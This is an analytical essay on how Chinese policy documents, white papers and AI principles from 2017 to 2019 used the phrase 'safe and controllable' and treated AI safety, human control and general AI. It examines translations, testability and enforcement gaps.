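The plan called for the core AI industry to grow from about 21 billion dollars in 2020 to about 147 billion in 2030, at the exchange rates that Roberts and colleagues use. They describe the plan as a "wish list" with strong incentives attached. Those incentives favoured growth, because provincial politicians serve short terms and win promotion largely on economic performance. They had strong reason to attract AI companies and much less reason to build a testing centre that might slow those companies down. The city of Tianjin set up a 5-billion-dollar AI fund at around the time the plan came out.

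Private investment also shifted towards China, whose start-ups received 11% of the world's equity funding for AI start-ups in 2016 and 48% in 2017, according to Singer and Sheehan. The plan appeared halfway through 2017, so it cannot explain the whole jump. In Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026), the industry minister puts the core industry at more than 1.2 trillion yuan for 2025. If the ministry still counts the same businesses, that is three times the State Council's target for 2025 and already above the one for 2030. The safety target has no number, so it cannot be checked in the same way.

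The plan calls for balancing encouragement of development with "reasonable regulation", and its guiding ideology includes preparing for risks and challenges. DigiChina's translation omits that last phrase, but the Foundation for Law and International Affairs includes it in its translation of the State Council text. But the plan sometimes presents safety rules mainly as a way to support growth. It calls for prompt work on safety regulations for self-driving vehicles and service robots, in order to lay a legal foundation for the "rapid application of new technology".

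In much of the document, *anquan* means using AI to protect people. The State Council wanted AI to help keep nuclear power stations safe, spot contaminated food and warn of earthquakes and floods. In the section on public safety, it also called for products that combine sensors, video analysis and biometric identification, for use in criminal investigation, counter-terrorism and the general management of society. Officials were to upgrade security equipment in important public places.

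In the plan's first chapter, the State Council wrote that AI could promptly detect "group cognition and psychological changes" and play an "irreplaceable role" in maintaining social stability. In the next paragraph, it listed social stability among the things AI might affect. It saw AI as both a possible source of disorder and a tool for preventing it. A government with this view could well want AI to be "controllable" in the sense that the state decides what people do with it.

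The plan uses nearly the same terms for monitoring society and monitoring AI. The public-safety section calls for a system of "monitoring and early warning and control", and the supervision paragraph calls for AI safety monitoring and early warning. However, the plan lists equipment only for the system that monitors society.

Officials were also quicker to carry out the policing part of the plan. Elsa Kania, another of the translators, wrote in August 2017 that the authorities were already using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents. Singer and Sheehan write that AI surveillance was widely deployed over the next few years. According to Roberts and colleagues, the authorities in Xinjiang added phone apps to track the Uyghur population. The State Council had named invasion of privacy as one of AI's dangers, but it aimed its remedies at industry and companies and proposed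 no check on the police.

### No account of how a system would fail

The plan did not describe an AI system going wrong. It gave no example of one that learns the wrong lesson from its data, pursues a badly specified goal, or works in the laboratory but fails in real use. It came closest in the passage on law and ethics, which called for ways to handle emergencies in complex AI scenarios. Such an emergency could be an accident, but the plan did not say what might cause one. The same passage proposed international research on "robot alienation" without explaining the term.

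This gap weakens the evaluation system, since testers need some idea of how a product might fail to decide what to test. Testers of a face-recognition camera might check how often it confuses two people, whether someone can fool it with a doctored photograph, or what happens when an officer trusts a false match. All three come under "risk", and the plan gives no reason to test any one of them first.

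The supervision paragraph also does not name an agency to run the system. The plan sets no duty to report accidents and no procedure for withdrawing a dangerous product or shutting one down. It has no provision for an off switch, a basic safeguard against loss of control in the AI-safety sense.

Some of this is normal for a State Council plan, which leaves the details to ministries. Singer and Sheehan offer another explanation, that Chinese leaders at the time thought of AI as a set of specific applications, such as computer vision, speech recognition and industrial automation. On that view, a faulty AI product may have seemed much like any other faulty product, with no need for a separate theory. But the drafters did include details on other subjects, such as smart orchards and smart fisheries in the section on agriculture.

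## How did party leaders, ministries and advisers use the phrase after the 2017 plan?

Officials kept using the phrase after the 2017 Plan but did not define it for AI. Their technical advisers wrote more concretely about machines behaving unexpectedly, but seldom used the word "controllable" when they did. The company Tencent gave the plainest explanation of the word, as control by human beings.

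### What the industry ministry asked for

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology wrote its three-year action plan, dated 12 December 2017, to implement the State Council's plan. The Chinese text does not contain the word *kekong* ("controllable"). The document was a work programme for products, chips and factories up to 2020, and the ministry apparently saw no need for the phrase in it.

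*Anquan* appears often, especially in a section on cybersecurity. In New America's translation, the ministry wanted companies to get better at finding vulnerabilities, detecting attacks and responding to emergencies, especially in smart cars and smart homes. It also wanted them to pool their records of vulnerabilities and past cases. By 2020 China was to have the framework of an AI "security prevention and control system" and a basic platform for testing products and sharing information on threats. The ministry set no figures for these goals, but it did set figures for products, and a few of those targets relate to safety.

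| Product | Target for 2020 |
|---|---|
| Medical image diagnosis | Detect over 95% of common diseases in six areas of the body, with under 1% false negatives and under 5% false positives |
| Face recognition in complex, moving scenes | Over 97% effective detection and over 90% correct recognition |
| Consumer drones | Avoid obstacles in every direction and automatically keep out of controlled airspace |
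| Self-driving cars | A "reliable, secure, real-time" computing platform, with no figure for crashes |
| Smart factories | 10% fewer defective products |

The ministry defined neither the 95% medical target nor the 1% limit on missed cases, and it is unclear how they fit together. A system that misses fewer than 1% of diseased patients finds more than 99% of them, so the 95% target would be redundant if both figures measured the same thing. The ministry's face-recognition target allows failure in up to 10% of cases and sets no separate limit on false matches, which can lead to wrongful arrests.

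Only the drone target requires a limit built into the machine. The drone would have to stay out of controlled airspace, presumably even if its operator steered towards it. The ministry didn't call this "controllable", but the requirement is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word than anything in the 2017 Plan.

The ministry also wanted devices to cope better with unexpected and extreme conditions, and third parties to test the reliability and safety of key products. It proposed to look into adding AI equipment to a state scheme that helps pay insurance premiums on new machinery. This would have made buyers less wary of the risk of failure without reducing that risk.

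### One sentence in Xi's speech

In Xinhua's account of the October 2018 Politburo session (translated by New America), Xi Jinping discussed safety near the end, after research, industry, talent and public services. In one sentence, he said officials had to analyse and prevent the potential risks of AI, protect the people's interests and national security, and ensure that AI is "secure, reliable, and controllable". He then asked for research on legal, ethical and social issues, and for laws and ethical principles to keep AI's development "healthy".

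Most of the speech was about growth and rivalry. Xi called AI a "strategic handhold" for gaining the initiative in global technological competition and wanted China in the front ranks of AI theory. He also called for deep application of AI in public security, a few lines before the sentence on risk. Tai, Jonkhout and Webster (2018) summarised the session for foreign readers that month in *DigiChina Digest*. They led with competitiveness and quoted the call for laws and ethics, but left out the sentence on controllable AI.

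The State Council's 2017 Plan applied the three adjectives to the *development* of AI, while Xi, at least as Xinhua reported him, applied them to AI itself. His wording makes it a little easier to read "controllable" as a property of machines, but he was still talking about a whole technology and did not mention any way a machine might escape control.

Earlier in the speech, in a passage on research, Xi told officials to make sure that critical and core AI technologies are "firmly grasped in our own hands", a familiar demand for independence from foreign suppliers. If "controllable" had meant only that, Xi would have made the same demand twice, once under research and once under risk. So the speech is some evidence that the slogan meant more than independence from suppliers. It isn't strong evidence, because leaders often repeat themselves in speeches and the sentence on risk also mentions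 national security.

The two demands are fairly easy for an official to reconcile. A government can hardly inspect an AI system, or keep it running in a crisis, if a foreign company holds the code and can stop deliveries of chips, so owning the technology helps the state control it. But ownership does not make the technology predictable, and a Chinese face-recognition system can misidentify someone as easily as an American one. Rushing to catch up with foreign rivals could also leave less time for testing. Xinhua's account contains nothing about that trade-off.

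A working group of the national committee for information security standards (TC260) cited the sentence at the start of the committee's *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)*.

### Tan Tieniu's lecture to the legislature

The same month, Tan Tieniu, a computer vision specialist and deputy secretary-general of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, lectured on AI to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. His lecture, available in full in *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy* (Tan, 2018), distinguishes the two kinds of control more clearly than Xi did.

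Under the heading of laws and regulations, Tan told legislators that China had to ensure the "secure, controllable, and reliable development" of AI before it could truly enjoy the benefits. He thought Chinese law was lagging, and that the lag might hold back innovation. Under a separate heading, he raised a problem for engineers and industrial planners rather than lawyers. He called for an "independent and controllable" innovation ecosystem, meaning one that does not rely on foreign suppliers. His example was the recent American ban on selling to ZTE, a Chinese telecommunications company, which he called a disaster that China must not repeat. He also pointed out that no Chinese company was in the top ten of a 2018 ranking of AI chip makers.

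Tan spent much of the lecture on the limits of AI. Specialised systems had beaten the human champion at Go and matched professional stenographers at transcribing speech, with an error rate of 5.1%. General AI, however, was "still in its starting phase", and existing systems were very weak at abstraction and reasoning. Tan said AI was now usable, but that problems including reliability, interpretability and generalisation still kept it from being useful. Technical weaknesses like these can cause accidents, but Tan presented them as obstacles to progress.

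The "misconceptions" he listed included the beliefs that AI was about to surpass human intelligence completely and that robots would rule the world within 30 years. He warned that such ideas would harm AI's development and said scientists had a duty to correct them. Yet he also called human-level machine intelligence the field's "grand ultimate goal" and described the move towards general AI as an inevitable trend, so his objection was mainly to the timetable. His lecture didn't address whether people could control such a system once they had built it, which is an odd omission since he considered general AI inevitable.

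In DigiChina's translation, Tan includes "loss of control over security" among AI's possible social problems. The phrase appears alongside similar "losses" of legal precision, moral standards, ethical order and privacy, and the examples that follow are mostly legal puzzles, such as Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot. It should therefore not be read as the AI-safety idea of loss of control. Tan was better informed about deliberate harm, and cited a February 2018 report by Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and others on malicious uses of AI.

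### Two white papers on risk

The China Electronics Standardization Institute (CESI), a think tank under the industry ministry, published its *Artificial Intelligence Standardization White Paper* in January 2018. About 30 organisations helped to write it. The title page lists Huawei, Baidu and Tencent, along with the Chinese subsidiaries of IBM and Intel, two of the American suppliers that had worried Chinese commentators a few years earlier.

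The safety section, translated by New America, deals much more directly with how AI systems behave than the 2017 Plan did. The institute started from the fact that a running AI system makes decisions without further instructions from a controller. Those decisions might have unforeseen consequences, and even the designers might be unable to predict their product's risks. This describes technical failure and comes close to describing loss of control.

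The institute then compared AI with nuclear technology. A nuclear programme needs expensive plants, which a government can watch, but a skilled person can make an AI product anywhere, and its spread is hard to track. The institute concluded that the old methods of control would not work and that regulators should turn to ethical requirements. This is a weak answer, because ethical requirements are least likely to restrain unknown developers working outside any institution.

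CESI's point about goals is better. The institute reasoned that what an AI system pursues depends on how people set it up, so its design goals should match the interests and ethics of most humans. The system would then make relatively safe decisions even in new surroundings. AI researchers now call this problem *alignment*. CESI assumed that good initial settings would be enough, and the safety section contains nothing on how to stop or correct a system that has learned something its designers did not intend. Elsewhere in the paper, CESI called for regulation and assessment of AI systems that directly affect human safety and might threaten people.

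The State Council had aimed its privacy remedies at industry, but in the section on privacy, the institute warned that government departments and their staff might also misuse citizens' data.

The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) published a white paper on AI *anquan* in September 2018. CNAS (2019), an American defence think tank, calls CAICT an influential government think tank. In the excerpts translated by New America, the white paper divides the risks of AI into six classes.

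| Class of risk | What the academy put in it | How the harm mostly arises |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Vulnerabilities and back doors in infrastructure and learning frameworks; malicious use of AI | Attack |
| Data | Biased training data, tampering, leaks of private data | Accident or attack |
| Algorithm | Faulty design and decisions, black-box algorithms, defects in models | Accident |
| Information | AI used to spread information; the content of smart products | Misuse, or content the state objects to |
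| Societal | Structural unemployment, damage to ethics, possible injury | Often from AI that works as intended |
| National security | Effects on the military, public opinion and the political system | Military or political use |

The academy clearly included technical failure. It named flaws of deep learning that researchers elsewhere would recognise, including decisions that nobody can explain and poor adaptation to uncertain environments. It wanted standards for algorithms and pilot schemes for supervising the safety of self-driving cars and service robots. But none of the classes covers a system that people can no longer stop.

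The academy used "controllable" in two ways. It wanted the "secure and controllable development" of sensors, smart chips and basic algorithms, to solve what it called the "stranglehold" problem in the foundations of AI. This is the older meaning, which concerns suppliers. The academy also told the government to keep the effects of new technology on industry and society within a "controllable range", which is a matter of public order and economic management. Neither use refers to stopping a machine. The academy wanted AI to be more consistent with human values, but it said so in a passage on ethics, next to a call to avoid an arms race between countries, and did not connect the idea with control.

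Their idea of *anquan* also included using AI for censorship and for monitoring public opinion, both of which they counted among AI's "security applications". After accidents with immature products such as self-driving cars, they wanted the authorities to steer public opinion and reduce anxiety, as well as improve the products.

### Shanghai and the companies

The most direct reference to runaway machines in these months came from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in September 2018. *Nation aims to boost AI to benefit world* (He, 2018), in China Daily, reported that Xi sent the conference a letter offering to develop AI, maintain security and share the results with other countries. The next day, industry experts and academics released the Shanghai Initiative for Safe and Secure AI Development. Its English title avoids the ambiguity of *anquan* by using both "safe" and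 "secure".

*Security paramount in AI field* (He, 2018) reports that the signatories wanted risk assessment and oversight of critical processes such as the "self-improvement and self-replication of machines". This is a concern about loss of control in the AI-safety sense, because the people who start a program that rewrites or copies itself could become unable to control it. The rest of the initiative covered responsibility for harm, privacy and military abuse. The initiative was a pledge, and China Daily's report does not name a body that would assess the risks.

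The city government supported a similar text the following summer. An expert committee launched on 2 July 2019 issued an initiative with eight objectives, among them "facing the future", clear responsibilities, privacy and peaceful use. The Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Industry Security Expert Advisory Committee was established* (2019) doesn't mention the 2018 initiative, but the two texts' themes overlap so much that the experts probably worked from the earlier one. The commission's summary doesn't mention self-improving machines.

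At the 2018 World Artificial Intelligence Conference, Robin Li, the head of Baidu, called *anquan kekong* ("safe and controllable") the highest principle of AI but did not explain what it required, according to the transcripts in Fujian University of Technology's *2018 世界人工智能大会部分嘉宾演讲内容整理分享*. Jack Ma of Alibaba did not use the phrase. On safety, he said government officials should care whether people die on the roads and let the market decide whether driverless cars wipe out the taxi trade. The State Council evidently disagreed, since it had put employment in the same sentence as "safe and controllable".

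Pony Ma, the head of Tencent, asked whether AI could become knowable, controllable, available and reliable. Under "controllable" he asked how to keep AI from harming individuals or humanity as a whole, and whether a particular person must ultimately be responsible for an AI system's decisions. He did not offer answers, and *Business leaders have their say on AI* (Zhang, 2018) also reports these as questions to the industry.

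The Tencent Research Institute, the company's research arm, turned the questions into principles under the English acronym ARCC, pronounced "ark" after Noah's. In its summary, "controllable" means effective control by humans. The institute says developers should set boundaries on where AI may be applied, take precautions against its risks, and ensure that any future general AI or superintelligence serves the interests of humanity. It lists cyberattacks and other unintended consequences under "reliable". Tencent therefore distinguished between whether a system works properly and whether people remain in charge of it, which the official slogan had combined.

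Jason Si, the institute's dean, explained the principle in the World Economic Forum's *These rules could save humanity from the threat of rogue AI* (2019). He wrote that humans must always be in charge, but that fear of extinction by general AI should not stop people from developing new technology. His standard was whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks, with precautions against foreseeable risks. This standard works reasonably well for a self-driving car, which Tencent was then testing in Shenzhen, but it is much harder to apply to a general AI, whose worst risks might be ones nobody had foreseen.

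## What safety requirements did the two sets of 2019 principles contain?

Both sets of 2019 principles call for developers to keep improving the controllability of AI systems. The 2017 Plan had mostly used "controllable" to describe the development of AI as a whole. The newer usage is closer to what AI-safety researchers mean by the word, although neither set of principles specifies how controllable a system has to be.

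Safety takes up a small part of each text. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) arranged its fifteen principles under three headings.

| Heading | Principles |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Do Good; For Humanity; Be Responsible; Control Risks; Be Ethical; Be Diverse and Inclusive; Open and Share |
| Use | Use Wisely and Properly; Informed Consent; Education and Training |
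| Governance | Optimizing Employment; Harmony and Cooperation; Adaptation and Moderation; Subdivision and Implementation; Long-term Planning |

The eight Governance Principles are not grouped this way. They cover harmony between people and machines, fairness, inclusion, privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration and "agile" governance, which adapts as the technology changes. Both texts end with a call for research on the risks of more advanced AI.

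### "Control Risks" in the Beijing AI Principles

Under "Control Risks", BAAI called for continuous efforts to improve the "maturity, robustness, reliability, and controllability" of AI systems. In ordinary engineering usage, a mature technology is well past the prototype stage, a reliable system does its job consistently, and a robust one keeps doing it in unusual or hostile conditions. "Controllability" has no equally settled meaning.

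These four qualities are meant to protect three things: data, the AI system and the environment around it. In the English version, BAAI wanted "security" for the data, "safety and security" for the system and "safety" for the environment. A warehouse robot's data, for example, is secure if nobody can steal or alter its maps and camera footage. The robot is safe and secure if neither a software bug nor an intruder can disable it. Its environment is safe if the robot doesn't run into the people working nearby.

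The Chinese text uses *anquan* in all three places, and the English version translates it differently each time. BAAI published the English version itself, and a reprint in a German data-protection journal has the same wording, so it is better evidence of what the drafters meant than an outside translation would be. They evidently had in mind accidents, such as a robot injuring a bystander, as well as attacks.

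BAAI put transparency, explainability and predictability under a separate principle, "Be Ethical", alongside fairness and bias reduction. It also wanted systems to be more traceable, auditable and accountable. A month later, the expert committee made most of these qualities part of safety. That seems the better place for them, because an operator who can't tell what a system is doing will struggle to control it.

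### The "safe and controllable" principle, term by term

The fifth of the Governance Principles is titled *anquan kekong*. According to the Chinese original, AI systems should keep improving in transparency, explainability, reliability and controllability, and "gradually achieve" four further qualities. The committee also called for more robustness and resistance to interference. It didn't define any of these terms.

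The closest thing to a set of definitions is in the white paper published four months later by a working group of TC260, the security standards committee. The table uses the white paper's definitions of transparency, controllability and robustness, and the ordinary technical meanings of the other terms. The last column is a judgement about practice at the time.

| Term | Rough meaning | Could an inspector test it in 2019? |
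|---|---|---|
| Transparency (透明性) | People can see a system's functions, components and processes | Partly, by checking documents |
| Explainability (可解释性) | People can understand why it made a decision | Hardly at all for large neural networks |
| Reliability (可靠性) | It performs a task consistently | Yes, for a well-defined task |
| Controllability (可控性) | People can prevent its abuse, deliberate or not | Only for particular functions, such as a stop button |
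| Auditability (可审核) | Someone can examine what it did | Yes, if it keeps records |
| Supervisability (可监督) | Someone can oversee it in use | Only with a supervisor and rules to apply |
| Traceability (可追溯) | People can follow a result back to its causes | Partly, through records of data and changes |
| Trustworthiness (可信赖) | People have good reason to rely on it | No, because it depends on all the others |
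| Robustness (鲁棒性) and resistance to interference (抗干扰性) | It keeps working under disturbance or harsh conditions | Partly, against known kinds of disturbance |

The TC260 working group defined controllability as the ability to control AI assets so that nobody can abuse them "intentionally or unintentionally", and included verifiability and predictability in it. This definition is mainly about what people do with AI and doesn't mention stopping a system that is misbehaving. Predictability, however, is a property of the system itself, and an unpredictable system is harder to control.

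Elsewhere in the white paper, the group listed controllability among the "traditional cybersecurity attributes", which fits the phrase's history in information technology. Its overall definition of AI *anquan* then included the seven other attributes it had just described but omitted controllability, which suggests that even standards specialists had not settled where the term belonged.

### What testers could do at the time

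TC260's working group reported that China had no official security standards for AI itself. The committee did have standards for related products, such as fingerprint and iris recognition systems. In 2018, an open-source software league had also published a specification for assessing the reliability of deep-learning algorithms, from requirements through to operation. Developers could use it voluntarily, so reliability was arguably the most testable quality.

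Methods for testing robustness were less developed. Researchers had shown that slight changes to a stop sign could make a vision system read it as a speed limit sign. A tester could repeat that experiment on a new product, but an international standards committee was still working on general methods for neural networks. The white paper also cited research which found that more accurate models tend to be less robust against such attacks. A company that made its model more accurate to meet the reliability requirement might therefore have made it less robust, and the committee gave no guidance on which should come first.

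Testing also had limits that better standards would not have removed. The working group acknowledged that AI systems often operate in environments with too many possible states to examine in detail, and that a system that keeps learning after its release may be hard to predict. In either case, a buyer could learn fairly little from good laboratory results.

Explainability was mostly an aspiration. Deep-learning systems had millions or even billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the working group wrote that developers found them hard to explain. With the phrase "gradually achieve", the committee acknowledged that AI systems were not yet auditable or trustworthy. But it set no date or minimum standard, so a developer could claim to be following the principle while making very slow progress.

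### The official English and DigiChina's translation

Two English versions appeared on 17 June 2019, the day the committee released the text. One was the official version, under the name of the National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence, and the other was a DigiChina translation published by New America. Their differences affect how demanding the safety principle looks.

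| Chinese | Official English | DigiChina |
|---|---|---|
| 安全可控 | "Safety and Controllability" | "Secure/safe and controllable" |
| 逐步实现可审核、可监督… | "easier to audit and monitor" | "gradually achieve auditability, supervisability" |
| 高度关注…安全 | safety "should be ensured" | "Pay close attention to" safety/security |
| 抗干扰性 | "anti-interference performance" | "tamper-resistance" |
| 管控能力 | "control capacities" | "management capabilities" |

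The official English is too strong on safety, since it requires safety to be ensured while the Chinese only calls for close attention to it. It is too weak on auditing, since it only requires systems to become easier to audit, while the Chinese requires them to eventually become auditable.

DigiChina's translation is more literal on both points, and its "secure/safe" preserves the ambiguity of *anquan*. But "tamper-resistance" is too narrow, because tampering requires a person, whereas *ganrao* (干扰, "interference") also covers sun glare on a camera or static on a radio link. Someone relying on DigiChina's wording could think the requirement covers only attacks, when it also covers accidents.

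DigiChina also translated *guankong* as "management" here, though it had used "control" for the same word in its translation of the 2017 Plan. The different wording hides the fact that the committee was repeating a goal the State Council had already set for 2025, the ability to assess and control AI safety.

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. The order of the three adjectives evidently meant nothing, since a short introduction published with the Chinese text has "safe, controllable and reliable" and the preamble has "safe, reliable and controllable".

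Zeng Yi, who helped draft both texts, later distinguished the two senses of *anquan* in an interview, *Yi Zeng* (Jia 2020). He said that safety requires models that act as people want and avoid harmful side effects, while security requires models that can withstand aggression. As an example of a weakness, he described an image recognition system that mistook a 3D-printed turtle for a gun. If a child carried the turtle past a surveillance camera, he said, the consequences might be disastrous. Zeng also told Jia that the Governance Principles call for AI to be free from "unintended harm". Those words aren't in the text, but they are a reasonable summary of the purpose of robustness and reliability.

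### Misuse and responsibility

The expert committee named three kinds of bad use. *Wuyong* (误用) is using AI wrongly, typically by mistake, *lanyong* (滥用) is using it excessively or without restraint, and *eyong* (恶用) is using it maliciously. The Chinese text calls for avoiding the first and prohibiting the other two. The official English version drops this distinction and calls for preventing "misuse, abuse and evil use" by all means.

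In both English versions, the same principle makes respect for "human rights" a premise of AI development. The Chinese text uses *renlei quanyi* (人类权益), the rights and interests of humankind, rather than *renquan* (人权), the usual term for human rights. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a 2021 report from MERICS, a German think tank on China, warned readers not to take the reference as an endorsement of liberal democratic values. The Chinese wording is another reason for that caution.

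BAAI treated misuse largely as a problem of ignorance. Under "Use Wisely and Properly", it wanted users to know how to operate a system as its designers intended and to understand its likely effects. This would help with a doctor who trusts a diagnostic program too much, but not with deliberate misuse. According to TC260's white paper, criminals in Zhejiang, Hubei and elsewhere used synthetic speech in 2017 to impersonate their victims' relatives, and they presumably already knew how their software worked. For such people, the Beijing AI Principles have only a general statement that nobody should use AI to harm human beings.

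The committee's chairman, Xue Lan, did have deliberate deception in mind. In *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019), he gave deepfakes, which are realistic fake videos made with AI, as an example of misuse. The committee also called for steps to prevent the use of AI in illegal activities, but left others to take them.

On responsibility, BAAI told researchers and developers to consider the risks of their products and "take concrete actions" to reduce them. It also wanted ways for users to withdraw their data or leave a service when something unexpected happened. The committee went further and called for an accountability mechanism that would set out the duties of developers, users and *shouyongzhe* (受用者), the people on the receiving end of AI. It's unclear what duties the committee had in mind for this last group, which would include patients whose scans an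 AI system reads. The official English version uses the vaguer term "relevant parties".

Neither set of principles specified who should pay when an AI system injures someone. Four months later, TC260's working group still listed medical misdiagnosis and self-driving car crashes as cases where the law left responsibility unclear.

### The industry alliance's draft pledge

The clearest demand for human control in these weeks came from an industry group, China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. On 31 May 2019, between the releases of the two sets of principles, it published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline and invited comments until 30 June. The alliance had more than 250 regular members, and its 29 vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei. A group of institutions led by CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, had set it up in 2017, and New America described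 it as apparently "pseudo-official".

DigiChina translates the title of Article 5 with the familiar phrase "secure/safe and controllable". Its first sentences resemble the other texts in calling for maturity, robustness and risk assessment. But signatories would also have to ensure that people could supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid the harm from "loss of system control". An inspector could test that fairly easily, for example by having a safety driver grab the wheel of a self-driving car and timing how long the computer takes to hand over control.

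The alliance probably had such ordinary machines in mind, and the article doesn't mention a system that resists its operators. "Loss of control" was also a loose term. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of it for AI in Chinese writing. The glossary gives the term two dimensions: a machine stops working according to rules or people's wishes, or people lose the ability to operate and manage it. Article 5 covers both, because human takeover is a remedy for a malfunction and also the ability that people might lose. It is the only safety clause in the three texts that specifies what a person must be able to do to a system.

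The alliance was also more practical about responsibility, calling for clear duties at every stage from research to operation so that people could quickly identify the responsible party after an accident. It suggested new kinds of insurance to spread the cost. Article 11 called for ways to measure principles such as controllability and explainability, which implied that no good measures existed yet. Article 10 committed signatories to ethical reviews and to building up industry supervision.

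Danit Gal, a technology adviser at the United Nations, singled out Article 10 in an essay for Nesta, a British innovation foundation. She thought it would bring much stronger implementation and oversight than other AI principles had, in China or abroad, "in the event that this joint pledge materialises". That condition is important because the document was a draft, and it was unclear at its release whether every member would sign a final version. The draft also listed no penalties for a company that signed and then broke its commitments.

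### Principles without enforcement

Critics quickly noticed the lack of enforcement. In June 2019, TechNode, a news site that covers Chinese technology, wrote that the Beijing AI Principles had more substance than those published days before by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. But it found that, like every other set of AI principles so far, they lacked concrete steps for carrying them out. BAAI had partly anticipated this criticism. Under "Subdivision and Implementation", it called for more specific guidelines for each field that uses AI, but left others to write them.

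TechNode also found the principles hard to take seriously while the Chinese state used AI to watch its citizens and single out ethnic minorities, though it thought the drafters had probably written in good faith. Better procedures for companies wouldn't answer this more serious objection, because the state was often the customer.

Two years later, MERICS similarly found that few Chinese companies had turned their ethical commitments into concrete procedures. One exception was Megvii, which had a seat on the expert committee. It had set up an ethics committee to advise its board, but one of the foreign members it listed said he had never joined. MERICS also named Megvii among the companies associated with software for tracking minorities, although the Governance Principles call for eliminating discrimination from the design and use of AI. According to MERICS, China's leaders saw no contradiction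 because they ranked security and stability above individual rights.

Members of the expert committee had answers to the complaint about procedures. Zeng told Zhang that educating developers and the public was the key to putting the principles into practice, because many engineers had no training in judging the long-term effects of their work. Li Renhan, another member, wanted regulators to steer AI while leaving "room for exploration and growth", and said AI was "not as uncontrollable or mystical as some people think". Li seems to have thought that controlling AI was mainly the regulators' job and not especially difficult.

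By 2020 Zeng wanted more than education. He told Jia that AI companies were using many unreliable models and that China needed a way to evaluate AI services for safety and security before their release. Jia asked whether AI research should have to pass a review board, as medical research does. Zeng supported ethics committees "in theory", but described them as a service to researchers and companies, not as a body that could stop a project. He also pointed to 11 pilot zones, including Beijing and Shanghai, that were working on local versions of the principles and regulations, but none of the measures he discussed dealt with state surveillance.

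Chinese regulators didn't need the principles to act against a misuse of AI. In August 2019 the face-swapping app ZAO angered its users over privacy and copyright, and regulators swiftly told its parent company to correct the problems. MERICS reports that the authorities soon issued rules requiring online services to review and label audio and video made with deep learning.

Tools for applying the principles came more slowly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2022), by January 2022 CAICT was working on tests and certificates for "trustworthy AI", and the science ministry was working on ethics review boards inside companies and research institutions. Ethics review was still at the pilot stage in 2026, when China Daily (2026) reported a new trial programme in selected provinces.

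## What did the documents say about general AI and superintelligence?

Of the four main texts, only the Beijing AI Principles name general AI or superintelligence. The Governance Principles mention "more advanced" future AI, and the 2017 Plan contains an odd phrase about robots that might refer to something similar.

### "Robot alienation" in the 2017 Plan

The State Council's plan calls for international cooperation in its passage on law and ethics. In DigiChina's translation, China was to do more research on problems that countries share, such as "robot alienation" and safety supervision. The plan does not define "robot alienation" (*jiqiren yihua*, 机器人异化), which was not an established term. In 2017, a web search for the Chinese words found little besides the plan.

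*Yihua* (异化) combines the characters for "different" and "transform". It is also the usual Chinese word for Marx's concept of alienation, in which workers lose control of what they make and it comes to dominate them. The phrase could therefore mean that robots turn into something alien, that they alienate people or, more loosely, that they take people's jobs.

If *yihua* (becoming alien) refers to the robots, the State Council wanted research on machines whose values or aims differ from those of their makers. The grammar favours this reading, because the noun before *yihua* usually names the thing that changes. The phrase also appears next to a mention of safety supervision, which supports the reading slightly. But nothing else in the plan supports it. A government that expected robots to acquire their own aims would presumably have wanted a way to stop them, and the plan doesn't provide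 one.

The Marxist reading is plausible because Chinese universities teach Marxism to all their students, so the drafters certainly knew the word in that sense. Yuan's *Is Artificial Intelligence to Rule or Serve Human Beings?* shows how a Chinese Marxist might approach the subject. It attributes both the benefits and the risks of AI to how people apply it, which depends on a society's mode of production. Someone who reasons this way would look for the danger in who owns the robots and how the owners organise work, and would see little point in studying the robots' values. However, Yuan was writing about AI in general, not about the plan's phrase.

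Job loss is the weakest of the three interpretations. The State Council had already discussed employment at length in plain terms and made it the near-term priority for supervision, so the Council had no obvious reason to raise it again in obscure language.

The Marxist reading and the one about alien values overlap. In Marx's account, something that people have made escapes them and comes to rule over them, and a robot that worked against its makers would be an unusually literal example. A drafter with a Marxist education could have chosen *yihua* for that reason. This is conjecture, and Chinese officials don't seem to have explained the phrase. Wang Zhigang did not mention it in Xinhua's account of the press briefing on the plan. It may be one of the terms that Creemers thinks the drafters included to placate part of the bureaucracy. The phrase is two words with no explanation, so it doesn't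 prove that the State Council was worried about misaligned AI in 2017.

### The Long-term Planning clause

The Beijing AI Principles are much clearer. In the last of the fifteen, a two-sentence principle titled "Long-term Planning", the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence called for encouraging continuous research on the potential risks of augmented intelligence, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence. It also suggested considering "strategic designs" to ensure that AI will always benefit society and nature.

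Augmented intelligence differs from the other items in this list. Zeng Yi, the lead drafter, later used the term for people whose abilities technology has extended, for example through an implant that connects the brain to a computer. In the 2017 Plan, China's State Council had made augmented intelligence based on cooperation between people and machines one of its priorities for AI development, so the academy was calling for research on the risks of something the government was trying to build.

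The "Long-term Planning" clause doesn't commit anyone to anything. Its verbs are "encouraged" and "considered", and the academy did not specify who should do either. In "Be Responsible", by contrast, the academy asked researchers and developers for "concrete actions". A company could build a general AI without studying its risks and still not violate "Long-term Planning", because somebody else might be doing the research. The academy did not offer to fund any research. It also set no point at which developers should slow down or stop, such as when a system learns to improve its own code.

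"Strategic designs" could also mean two things: particular ways of designing AI systems, or plans that a government or society makes in advance. Zeng had used almost the same words a few months earlier, apparently to mean planning in advance.

The clause doesn't include the word "controllable". The academy used "controllability" only in "Control Risks", which covers AI systems in general, and did not ask whether people could control a superintelligence. So even in the one text that names superintelligence, the drafters did not connect it with the official slogan.

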